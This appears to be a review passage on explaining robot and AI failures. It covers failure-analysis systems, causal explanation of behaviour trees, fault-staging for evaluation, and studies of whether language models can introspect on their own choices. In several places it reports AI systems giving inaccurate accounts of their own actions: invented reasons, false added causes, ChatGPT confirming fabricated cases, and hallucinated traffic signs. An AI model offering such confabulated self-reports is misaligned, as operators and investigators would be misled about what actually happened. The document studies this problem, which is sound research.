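1. It describes each moment. An object detector finds the objects in the camera image, a depth camera supplies their positions, and hand-written rules convert the positions into relations. For example, one object counts as "inside" another if the other's outline encloses more than half of its measured points. Other networks choose a state for each object from a fixed list, such as "turned on", and label any sound above a set volume.
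2. It drops the moments when nothing changes. It keeps a frame if an object's state or relations have changed, if a sound starts or stops, or if a step of the robot's plan ends. Each of these frames becomes a few lines of text with the time, the action under way, the visible objects and any sounds.
3. It looks for the step that failed. GPT-4 receives the description from the end of each step and answers whether the step achieved its goal.
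4. It asks for the cause. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives the history up to that point and explains what happened. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 receives the plan and the final state of the scene, and explains what was wrong with the plan.

In one simulated run, a robot had to boil water. GPT-4 approved each step until 00:44, when the robot tried to put the pot on the stove with an empty gripper. The history entry for 00:36 recorded an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 explained that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

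The history shows when the pot fell but not why the gripper released it, so any explanation GPT-4 gave for the release would be a reconstruction. Explanations of bad plans are better supported. When a plan put the pot on the fourth burner but switched on the second, GPT-4's explanation identified the mismatch. That explanation was a report, because GPT-4's input included the plan that had controlled the robot.

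On a real robot arm, human evaluators accepted REFLECT's explanations for 11 of 16 failures in carrying out a plan and 11 of 14 failures in the plan itself. Without sound, the first figure fell to 8 of 16. When Liu and colleagues replaced their descriptions with ordinary image captions, such as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", it fell to 1 of 16. The explanations therefore depend heavily on what the robot records. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) compared its robot-narration system with REFLECT on a robot that had no microphone, so REFLECT ran without sound, one of its more useful inputs.

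A person acted out each of the real-world failures by steering the arm by remote control, following a written plan. No policy chose the arm's actions, so the explanations could not be checked against a policy's reasons. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is weaker on faults in low-level control, because the written history contains little information about them.

### Training models on staged failures

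More recent systems train a vision-language model directly on images of failures instead of using a written history. This takes thousands of examples, and collecting them on real robots is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers mostly create the failures artificially.

In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote controllers for 14 simulated tasks, then swapped in code that caused an error at a chosen step. The six kinds of error included skipping a step, picking up the wrong object and not closing the gripper far enough. Another 480 failures, which people produced by remote control on a real arm, brought the total to 9,440 failed runs. Each run came with a description of the fault, which directly supplied the correct answers to questions such as which step went wrong. For open questions about why the task failed, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers from the video and the description.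 People then checked the answers for quality.

The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 79.10 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.42 for GPT-4o. The average covers eight kinds of question, including what task the robot is doing and how it should recover, and another language model grades the open answers for correctness, relevance and completeness. The score is therefore not the percentage of explanations that were right. The model's training data also included the same six kinds of error that appeared in the test. On videos of the real arm, its lead over GPT-4o shrank to about three points.

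Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried the RoboFAC model on other failures while testing their system, *Guardian*. On real-robot cases derived from Liu and colleagues' data, RoboFAC could tell success from failure for only 25% of attempted steps and 5% of plans. The format may partly explain these results, since RoboFAC learned from videos and this test used before-and-after images or a written plan.

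Pacaud and colleagues made their training failures by altering successful runs. With recordings of real robots, they usually kept the images and rewrote the instruction. If a robot had correctly put a spoon in a pot, for example, the new instruction might mention a fork. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to notice a mismatch, but it can't teach the model why a robot would pick up the wrong object, because the robot in the recording did nothing wrong.

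Guardian also learns to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its training examples came from a larger vision-language model, which was given the reason each attempt failed and wrote step-by-step reasoning leading to it. Training on this reasoning and producing it during the test raised accuracy from 80% to 83% for attempted steps and from 78% to 84% for plans. These figures measure only whether Guardian correctly called each case a success or a failure, so a correct verdict counts even if the reason given for it is wrong.

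*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasons that a model gave for its verdicts on robot failure. The model watches a video, writes a verdict and a reason, then revises both while viewing the same video again. It repeats this process several times in parallel and keeps the version in which it is most confident. A language model scored how close each reason was in meaning to a reference reason. The reference reasons came from the injected faults for simulated tasks, and people wrote them for real warehouse robots. On one set of simulated tasks, revision brought the reasons closer to the injected faults, raising the score from 0.475 to 0.676 after one round and 0.717 after three. In one of the warehouse datasets, the final score was only 0.503.

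However, the researchers observe that revision tends to change the written reason to fit the verdict, because the model is usually better at verdicts. In their example, the model correctly detects a failure but gives the wrong reason. It then rewrites the reason to agree with the verdict, and only later gives an accurate one. The model gets no new evidence between rounds, so if it settles early on a wrong but consistent explanation, later rounds could make it more confident without correcting the error.

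These models can still be useful. Ye and colleagues used theirs to monitor a real arm controlled by a VLA and suggest corrections. With up to four corrections per trial, the arm succeeded in 61% of trials, compared with 48% when it tried again without them. Instructions about how to move the gripper worked better than instructions about which task step to do next. An instruction like "Move the gripper to the left" helps regardless of why the policy missed, which is one reason better recovery is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

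In the simulated runs, "the gripper did not close far enough" is a true and fairly complete explanation, because a few lines of code caused the fault. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model had made the same mistake, the sentence would describe the fault but not explain why the policy made it, and none of these datasets contains that explanation.

### Reading the robot's own picture of the scene

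In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave a language model some of the robot's internal records. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. Its control program lists the kinds of object it can recognize, the objects it has currently located, and the actions it can't currently offer, along with the missing condition for each action.

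When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model identifies the object and the action, then searches the lists. If it finds "green_mug" among the recognizable objects but not among those currently located, it explains that the robot hasn't detected the mug. The same missing entry stops the control program from offering the grasp. If the program had listed the mug as located but some other condition for grasping it had not been met, the explanation would have been different.

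In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, explanations of missing objects were always correct, and explanations of missing conditions were correct 79% of the time. The same language model did considerably worse when given the camera image and a general description of the robot instead of the internal records. Most of its mistakes with the records seem to have come from odd names. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a short glossary raised accuracy on missing conditions to 92%. The tests were small, with 13 situations for missing objects and 11 for missing conditions, each run three times. The grades averaged one researcher's judgments with those of the language model that wrote the explanations.

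The records can be wrong. If the control program lists a closed drawer as open, the robot won't offer to open it, and the true explanation is that the drawer is listed as open. The user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system corrects the entry. A model given only the camera image would detect a closed drawer but have no access to the mistaken entry.

### All the logs at once, or one part at a time

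A robot's logs contain much more than lists of objects, and one way to explain a failure is to give all of them to a language model and ask what went wrong. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a more selective one on TIAGo, a mobile robot set up as a home assistant in a studio apartment.

HEXAR has a separate explainer for each of the robot's five modules:

- For the planner, a language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step.
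- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation logs, with a list of examples of what various problems look like in them.
- For asking people for help, a causal model calculates what would have changed the outcome.
- For speech, the explainer is a fixed sentence for when the robot runs out of time before it finishes talking.
- For recommending pizzas, an established method called LIME estimates which ingredients mattered most to the choice.

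When a user asks a question, a selector checks whether the plan was invalid or a module failed, and calls only the explainer for the part that failed. If nothing failed, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers staged 20 situations, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's way, shortening the time limit for speech, or replacing the planner's output with a faulty plan. They recorded each situation with three versions of the task, for a total of 60 recordings, and asked three questions about each recording, from "What happened?" to questions that mentioned the specific problem. Each method therefore produced 180 explanations.

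The researchers compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs and settings, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers. They had set up the situations themselves, so they knew the *root cause* of each failure, meaning the earliest fault or condition within the system being examined whose removal would have prevented the failure. Three of the researchers graded the explanations without knowing which method had produced them.

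| | HEXAR | One model with all the logs | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contains a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Names the root cause and contains nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The single model had all the information that HEXAR used but still missed the root cause in more than a quarter of its answers, so access to the record does not ensure a correct explanation.

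The merged version usually found the cause, but about a quarter of its answers combined the true cause with a false statement. In one case, the robot was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation, and the user asked why it hadn't brought the coffee. HEXAR correctly answered that the robot couldn't navigate while charging. The merged version gave the same reason, but falsely added that the plan had been wrong because the robot had tried to go to the living room without first fetching the coffee from the kitchen.

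An operator who checked that answer would find the charger connected and might reasonably believe the rest. Someone could then spend a day repairing a planner that worked. Love and colleagues trace most of the merged version's false statements to the planner's explainer, which often reported problems in plans that had none. A language model that is asked why a task failed and shown only the plan tends to find fault with the plan. HEXAR mostly avoids this by not querying the planner's explainer when another module has failed.

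That protection depends on the selector, which chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector wrongly called the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information. That answer is much better for an operator than an invented cause.

However, the conditions favored the selector, because the researchers matched each situation to one module and the log usually showed the failing module as failed. On a more complicated robot, a fault in one module may first appear as a failure in another, and Love and colleagues leave such dependencies largely to future work. The researchers used phi4 throughout, a language model small enough to run on a home computer, and a stronger model might do better with all the logs. The 180 answers came from only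 20 situations, so they are not 180 independent tests.

The single model was competitive with HEXAR on planning and navigation, where HEXAR also relies on a language model. It did poorly mainly on asking people for help, the skill for which HEXAR uses a causal model. That skill involves finding a person, approaching them, making the request and confirming that they have done what was asked.

### Calculating what would have changed the decision

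Three of the HEXAR researchers have also developed a causal method for robots that run on *behavior trees*, a common format for a robot's decision logic. A program runs through the tree repeatedly from top to bottom and left to right. Each node at the end of a branch checks a condition or carries out an action, and returns "success", "failure" or "running". Other nodes control the order in which branches run. A *sequence* runs its branches one after another and stops if one fails, while a *fallback* tries them in order until one succeeds.

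*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) converts a robot's behaviour tree into a causal model. Some of the causal links follow from the tree's structure. In a sequence, for example, an action runs only if the check before it succeeded. Engineers supply the rest, including which variables each node reads and changes, and how those variables affect one another. Unlike a surrogate, this model contains the decision logic that runs the robot.

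The user asks why one thing happened instead of another. The program restores the values from the moment in question and changes, one at a time, each earlier variable that could have had an effect. After each change, it recalculates what would have followed. It keeps the changes that produce the alternative outcome. If no single change does, it tries two at once, then three, up to a set limit.

Their paper works through a small example, which is easier to follow with some invented labels. Suppose a delivery robot's tree starts with a fallback. Its first branch is a sequence that checks whether the doorway is clear and then drives through, and its other branch tells the robot to wait. The variable "doorway_clear" is false, so the check fails and the robot waits. The engineer asks why the check failed and did not succeed. Four earlier values could matter, and the program tries changing each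 one:

| Change | What would happen to the check |
|---|---|
| The fallback does not run | It never runs |
| The sequence does not run | It never runs |
| The check itself does not run | It never runs |
| "doorway_clear" is true | It succeeds |

Only the last change produces the result the engineer asked about. The program returns the explanation that the check failed because "doorway_clear" was false and would have succeeded if the variable had been true. If the engineer asks why the robot didn't drive through, the program returns two explanations, that the check failed and that "doorway_clear" was false. The changes are interventions like the mat on the shiny floor, except that the program makes them by calculation.

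To test the method, the researchers generated hundreds of small random trees and simulated worlds. They ran each tree once, flipped one starting variable and ran it again. The flip changed the behavior in 687 of 1,800 cases, and in each of these they asked the program to explain the first difference between the two runs. The explanations included the flipped variable in all 687 cases.

This 100% mostly confirms that the search works as designed, because the program tries every relevant single change, one of those changes undoes the flip, and the causal model described the simulated world exactly. The program also returned 3.7 explanations on average, and as many as 14, without indicating which one the researchers had planted. All of them were valid in the sense that the change would have produced the other behavior, but an explanation such as "because the sequence ran" rarely tells an engineer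 what they want to know.

The comparison with language models used a more realistic task. A simulated robot shows a person a series of items to remember, then decides whether to continue, repeat the series, offer encouragement or stop. The tree has 33 nodes and the world has 26 variables. Changing one trait of the simulated person, such as memory or frustration, altered the robot's behavior in 196 of 200 runs. The researchers gave two language models a description of the tree and the world, the full record of the run and examples of correct explanations. One version of the prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several.

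| Explainer | Usable answers | Changed trait is among the reasons | Answers that cite a nonexistent variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the causal model | 196 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 190 | 6% | 188 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 195 | 20% | 161 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters), one reason | 195 | 45% | 8 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters), several reasons | 179 | 53% | 31 | 23.8 s |

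The percentages overstate the gap somewhat. The search returned almost ten explanations on average and up to 37, so it had many more chances to include the changed trait than a model that had to choose one. A model could also name a different variable that had mattered and still get no credit. The researchers also counted how often a model's reasons were among those the search had found. By this more generous standard, DeepSeek-R1 gave a matching reason 59% of the time when limited to one, and phi4 did so 4% of the time.

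Some of the nonexistent variables were slips, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no basis in the record, though they sound like variables a robot running a memory exercise would track. Both models are small by current standards, and Love and colleagues accept that a better-designed system of language models would probably score higher. They suggest using language models instead to translate the user's question into a formal query and the search results back into ordinary prose.

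### What the causal model has to get right

The search can return only causes that someone has put in the causal model. Suppose the delivery robot turned slightly before it reached the doorway, and this brought the lamp's reflection into view. If the engineers' model has no link between turning and what the camera detects, the search will stop at "doorway_clear was false" and give no sign that anything is missing. An engineer can ask why the variable was false, but the search can't return the turn as the reason.

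In the experiments, the researchers had written the simulated worlds, so they knew every causal link. Engineers with a physical robot have to work out the links themselves, and they are most likely to overlook the unusual ones that lead to surprising failures. The method also assumes that the same starting conditions always produce the same result, which is reasonable for most decision logic but less so for a gripper holding a wet cup.

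The search also needs a suitable log. An entry such as "navigation failed" records an outcome but not the values needed to recalculate it. Love and colleagues' program saves every variable change, node result and chosen action in order, so someone can restore the robot's state at any point and follow the causal links from there. This record is in effect a *causal log*, because it preserves the values that each decision depended on. Love and colleagues argue for continuously logging key events in sensing, decision-making and movement, as event recorders do for accident investigators. HEXAR, by contrast, works with whatever logs the robot already produces, which makes it easy to add but limits what it can explain.

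These methods are hard to apply to an end-to-end policy such as a VLA, because it has no node that checks whether the doorway is clear and no variable called "doorway_clear" to set to true. Engineers can still change the camera image or the instruction and rerun the policy, but they have to think of the changes themselves, whereas the causal model supplies a complete list of candidates. An image can also vary in far more ways than the model's 26 named variables.

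### Staging faults so that guesses score badly

Suppose 80 of 100 recorded failures happened because the gripper closed too weakly, and the other 20 had other causes. A program that always answers "The grip was too weak" scores 80%, even though it would give the same answer if the battery had died or the camera had come loose. A program that reads the logs and is right three times out of four, whatever the cause, scores only 75%, even though its answers depend on what went wrong.

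If the engineers stage 20 failures for each of the five causes, the scores become 20% and 75%. Scoring each cause separately in the original recordings and averaging the five scores gives the same result, though a score based on five failures will be very rough. HEXAR's test is well balanced, with each of its 20 situations contributing nine of the 180 explanations, so a program that always named the same cause would have scored about 5%. Guardian's data has equal numbers of successes and failures, so a model can't do well by always answering "success", but this doesn't balance the causes of the failures.

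Equal numbers don't help if an explainer can guess the cause from the scene. For example, if every weak grip in the test involves a wet cup, an explainer can name the cause without any information about the grip. The engineers should therefore stage cases that look the same but have different causes. HEXAR's situations include one where the robot won't navigate because it is charging and another where it won't because someone has switched on its joystick control.

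An engineer could also test the explanations with a decoy, like the twirling weight in Maier's experiment. For each cause of failure, a person could walk past in half of the runs, too far away to affect the robot. If the explanations blame the person in most of those runs, the explainer is relying on what appears in the scene rather than on what caused the failure.

Some runs should contain no fault. People often ask questions that assume something went wrong, and a language model can readily produce an explanation that fits the assumption, as the invented planning errors in HEXAR's merged version show. HEXAR's situations include a normal run in which the user questions how the robot moved, and Besch and colleagues' system has a category for users who ask why the robot can't do something that it can. It also makes sense to include faults that the explainer's designers didn't anticipate. HEXAR's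 navigation explainer worked from a list of example problems, and its scores don't show how it would handle a problem that wasn't listed. The best answer in such a case may be that the logs don't show the cause.

Finally, engineers have to confirm that a planted fault actually changed the robot's behavior. In the random behavior trees, 1,113 of the 1,800 flipped variables made no difference, so the researchers left those runs out of the score. This check matters even more with a VLA, because nobody can trace a fault through the policy. To test explanations of why a policy grips a cup by the rim, an engineer could cover the handle in half of the runs. If the policy grips the rim whether or not the handle is covered, "because the handle was hidden" is the wrong explanation, even in the runs where the engineer hid it.

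## Asking the model that acted why it did so

In some robots, a language model chooses the steps of a task, so an operator can ask that model to explain a choice. The model can use only the information still available when the operator asks. This is often the same kind of record a separate explainer would get, so asking the model that acted may be less of an advantage than it appears.

### What is left when the question arrives

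A hypothetical household robot uses a language model as its planner. The model receives the instruction "Bring me a mug", a camera image showing a white mug and a blue one, and a list of commands it can send to the robot's software. It writes a command, called a *tool call*, to pick up the blue mug, and the arm fetches it. Ten minutes later, the user asks the model why it chose the blue one.

Language models write text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the network passes its whole input through a stack of layers, each of which computes lists of numbers called *activations*. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Here "blue" might have had a probability of 0.55 and "white" 0.44. Whatever made "blue" slightly more likely, perhaps the angle of the handle or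 a bias learned in training, did so through the activations.

The robot's software typically saves the instruction, the model's earlier text, the tool call and its result ("grasp succeeded"). It may also save the image, or just a caption. It doesn't normally save the activations, or record that "white" was almost as probable as "blue". When the user asks why the robot chose the blue mug, the software adds the question to the saved text and the model writes an answer, again one token at a time. The model is likely to write "The blue mug was closer" whether or not distance affected the choice.

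The model makes the choice and explains it using the same *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, but these hold no trace of the choice because they are the same for every task. Similarly, a pocket calculator uses the same circuits for every sum, so nobody could recover yesterday's sums by inspecting the circuits.

The model can sometimes still access the computation behind its action, though. If the conversation continues with the original text and image still in it, the network either reuses stored intermediate results or computes them again, and later tokens can draw on the activations from earlier positions. This is no longer possible once the software replaces the image with a caption, trims the history to save space, or starts a new session. Even when the activations are available, they contain no reason for the part of the choice that was determined by random sampling.

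### An output like any other

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the general case against such explanations. Producing an explanation of an earlier output is "simply another execution of the language model", which strings together likely tokens to satisfy a request. A real explanation of how the model arrived at that output would refer to the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model can't access that information while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may well improve the answer, but the explanation still has no link to the mechanism. Sarkar calls these statements *exoplanations* because they come from outside the thing they explain, and thinks even "post-hoc rationalization" implies too much reflection.

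One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. This made the lawyers more confident without giving them any new evidence. The same may happen to an operator who asks a robot's planner whether it had a good reason for its route.

Sarkar proposes that the system state that it can't explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against what it produced. Such arguments can be useful. A person with an AI-written spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and a user deciding whether to approve a robot's plan can weigh the arguments regardless of how the model came up with the plan. They are much less useful to an investigator who wants to know why the robot chose a bad plan.

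The argument establishes that an explanation deserves no special trust just because it comes from the model that acted. Its stronger conclusion, that the explanation *cannot* reflect the mechanism, assumes that the model has no access to that mechanism, which is a question for experiments. Some findings fit this assumption. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate internally. In an example Anthropic reported in 2025, a model described the schoolbook method of addition although it had computed the sum another way. Other findings show more access than Sarkar allowed for. The evidence on both sides comes from models working with text, not from robots.

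### Describing a learned preference

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained language models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a hidden preference for each of five attributes, and the correct choice was the option with the higher score

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of attribute i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is how much the character cares about it. Suppose there are two attributes, and Samsa's preferences are −3 for noise and −1 for price. A quiet, expensive machine (noise 0.2, price 0.9) scores −1.5 and a louder, cheap one (noise 0.6, price 0.1) scores −1.9, so the model should learn to pick the quiet one.

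In training, the model saw only pairs of options and the right choices, not the preferences behind them. The researchers set these preferences at random, so the model could not guess them from common sense about washing machines. They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state the preferences as numbers, and compared its answers with the preferences implied by its actual choices.

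Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its self-descriptions correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but never became good at describing their choices. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between self-descriptions and choices ended up negative.

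The same network made the choices and described them at both stages, so sharing weights isn't enough to make the descriptions accurate. Accuracy seems to depend on where in the network training stores the preferences. In the later version they sat five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts of the network that put information into words to use them. One 40-layer model had described itself poorly, but its descriptions improved markedly when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

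Atkinson and colleagues also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described themselves. They measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to self-description, then compared the two patterns. Similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. Engineers with access to a model's weights might therefore be able to tell that its self-descriptions are unreliable without reading them.

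This ability is impressive, but it concerns a general tendency rather than a particular past event. A planner with this ability could correctly state that it favors mugs with visible handles. That wouldn't show that the handle decided its choice on a particular day, when the white mug might have been half hidden behind a kettle.

### What an outsider could have guessed

Researchers have also tested whether models' statements about themselves are more accurate than an outsider's guesses, the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people. Philosophers call self-knowledge that outsiders lack *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that only appeared to show it. After writing a sentence, a language model could name its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work showed that the model was relying on surface features of the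 sentence, which any reader could use.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same problem in a harder test. Researchers had given models a false claim in the prompt ("the capital of France is Rome") that conflicted with a fact from training ("Paris"), and measured from the activations how strongly each influenced the model. The models then had to predict which of three strength levels each case fell into. For the influence of the trained fact, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier was right 57% of the time, using only the initial codes for words such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them.

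*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, though performance on one task doesn't simply carry over to another. There is also the earlier experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Singh and colleagues accept that this result shows privileged access, but point out that the model may simply be simulating what it would do. For a robot, that would resemble rerunning the policy, which could be useful, but only if the model gets the same input as before, including the image.

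### Looking back within one conversation

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, challenges Sarkar most directly. Lindsey planted causes inside the network. He recorded the model's activations when someone asked about a concept such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, a step called *concept injection*.

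In one experiment, a model had to name the word that came to mind as it read an unrelated sentence. Lindsey replaced its answer with "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. But Claude Opus 4.1 was much more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the "bread" activation pattern while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended on its activations before the answer, which is the kind of access to a past computation that Sarkar ruled out.

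After accepting the word as its own, the model made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Its claim that it meant to say the word drew on an internal record, but the reason it gave was a rationalization. A planner might behave the same way if asked about tool calls that somebody had inserted into its history, correctly disowning some and inventing reasons for others.

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and even in successful trials, the model's remarks about how the thought felt may have been embellishment.

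Singh and colleagues doubt that the detection result shows even this much. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Similarly, a robot's planner that reports interference with its reasoning might only be reacting to a bad camera image. This criticism doesn't apply to the forced-word experiment, and the researchers couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

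### Robots that answer from a stored memory

Some roboticists avoid relying on self-knowledge by giving the answering model a memory to consult. This works best for questions about what happened.

In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained a network on images from a simulated household robot's camera. The network had no part in choosing the robot's actions. It answered questions about which objects were present, what the robot did and in what order, but not about why the robot acted. The researchers also trained a copy that received one fixed set of images for every run, so it could learn only what usually happens.

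| Question, in rooms not seen in training | Correct with the run's own images | Correct with the same images every time |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a certain object? | 91% | 64% |
| What did you do just before a certain action? | 87% | 52% |
| What did you do just after it? | 82% | 35% |
| Narrate the whole run, with no errors | 48% | 0% |

The images clearly matter, but the copy could guess a good deal from routine. The researchers dropped questions about whether one action came before another because the copy got over 80% of them right. A robot with a regular routine could therefore seem to have an excellent memory until something unusual happens. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence that they are correct. In one run, the network mistook a book for a pen, then repeated the mistake in an answer about the order of events and in both of its summaries.

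RONAR, the narration system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, gives GPT-4o summaries of the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and the task planner's record of earlier steps and their outcomes. Its explanations of failures on a real home robot were 19% better than with camera images alone. Human experts wrote the reference explanations, and the robot followed hand-programmed sequences of steps, so these mostly explained why a step failed rather than why a learned policy chose an action.

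Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, store a robot's history as a tree so that a language model can find the right moment in months of memories. The lowest level holds images, joint positions and the current action and goal. Above it are descriptions of the scene, then events, then goals, then a language model's summaries of longer periods. To answer a question, a language model starts from the top summary and opens the branches that look relevant. It can also have another model examine a stored image.

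The best version answered 30 questions about recordings from the humanoid robot ARMAR-7, which totaled 3.3 hours and were spread over two months. It got 43% correct and 70% at least partly correct. The researchers examined 20 flawed answers from another version and found that 19 involved a failure to find the right part of the tree. In one, the user asked about the most recent time the robot had picked up the milk, but the model described an earlier time.

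The tree can help answer some "why" questions. If the robot opened the fridge as part of the stored goal "fetch the milk", the model can report that goal as the reason. It can't report why the robot gripped the carton by its corner unless the memory includes what determined the grip.

In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the memory on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. When a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, it answered that it had not. Asked why not, it replied that it had never tried. When the user combined the two questions, it answered that the navigation had been aborted before it arrived, and that "the specific reason for the failure is not documented in the available history". Each question triggered a separate search of the memory, so nothing forced the answers to agree, and a user who stopped after the second question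 would have left with a false account. The last answer is the most useful because it includes both the event and the fact that its cause is undocumented.

The newer system also deletes memories to save space. It might keep a raw observation for 15 minutes by default, after which a language model scores its relevance. A score of 4 keeps it for four more such periods, or another hour, and a score of 0 deletes it. The scores follow rules learned from users' feedback, such as always remembering when the robot saw the medicine. On recordings from ARMAR-7, this feedback doubled the share of answers that were at least partly correct, from 24% in a first round of questions to 48% in a second. But people can ask a robot to remember only what they expect to matter. Nobody would have told the delivery robot to remember reflections on the floor, so the observations that explain its stop could be among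 the first deleted.

### Putting the question to a VLA

A search found no experiments that ask a VLA for its reasons after it has acted and check the answers against the actual cause. Foutter and colleagues instead study reasoning text that comes before the action. A VLA that takes in only the current camera image would find it especially hard to answer, because by the time someone asked about a grasp, it would no longer have the image it had acted on.

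*LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that predicts, alongside each action, how far the task has progressed, which event comes next and how uncertain the action is. The progress and event predictions feed into the computation of the action, so a saved record of them would be a better basis for a later explanation than video. But the paper cautions that the model may be relying on incidental cues, such as whether a hand is visible, and that a sensible-looking event prediction doesn't prove that the predicted intention decided the action. Testing whether it did still requires interventions.

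The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Engineers could start with the covered-handle test and keep the runs in which covering the handle changed the grasp. They would then ask the VLA for the reason, once with the original images still in its input and once in a new session with only the saved log, and ask an unrelated model the same question with that log. As with staged faults, the runs would need a mix of causes. If the VLA did no better than the unrelated model when both had only the log, having performed the action would have given it no advantage in that comparison. If it did better only with the original images, engineers would have to give the unrelated model those images too before concluding that the VLA had retained any information about its own reasons.

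## Reasoning text written before the action and read afterwards

Engineers can save the chain of thought that some VLAs write before each action, and a reviewer may later read it as the explanation of what the robot did. The text can precede the action without causing it, but it seems more trustworthy than an answer requested afterwards because the model had it as input when producing the action.

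Suppose the delivery robot from the doorway example runs on such a model. It writes, "A person is crossing the doorway, so I will wait," and stops. The network can use this sentence, the camera image and the robot's recent speed to compute the stop. If the lamp's reflection alone is enough to make the robot stop, it would have stopped whatever the sentence said. The sentence is then a rationalization, even though the log shows that it was written before the stop.

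### Reasons from a writer who knows the outcome

A VLA learns to write reasoning by imitating examples. Recordings of human drivers contain images, speeds and routes but not the drivers' reasons, so developers often have a language model write reasons afterwards.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of this kind called *DriveMind*, with about 50,000 examples from real driving logs. For each example, they gave GPT-4.1 the camera images, a list of facts such as the positions of nearby vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, and the path that the human driver then took, and asked it to explain the logic behind that path. They also told it to keep a "predictive" tone and avoid phrases like "according to the future". A reader could easily take one published example for a forecast. It states that the car will continue through a gentle left curve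 and slow toward the speed limit, which is what the recorded path shows.

People reviewed about 5,000 of the examples, checking whether the text described the scene correctly, whether its logic held, and whether it agreed with the driver's path. They found only two that needed rewriting. A reason can pass all three checks without being the one the driver had. The onlookers' reasons in BDD-X have the same limitation.

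Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects the reasons a language model writes. The model wrote reasons for each of 100 driving scenes twice. Both prompts asked it to infer a driving decision from the scene. The only difference was that one included ten coordinates giving the car's actual path over the next five seconds. Two people then rated the texts without knowing which prompt had produced them.

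The rate of severe hallucinations rose from 29% to 50% when the prompt included the path. These were made-up objects, events or traffic signals that mattered to the decision. In one case, the model invented a sign requiring a turn. Raters who compared the two texts for each scene preferred the one written without the path in 60.5% of comparisons and the one written with it in 24%, and called the rest ties.

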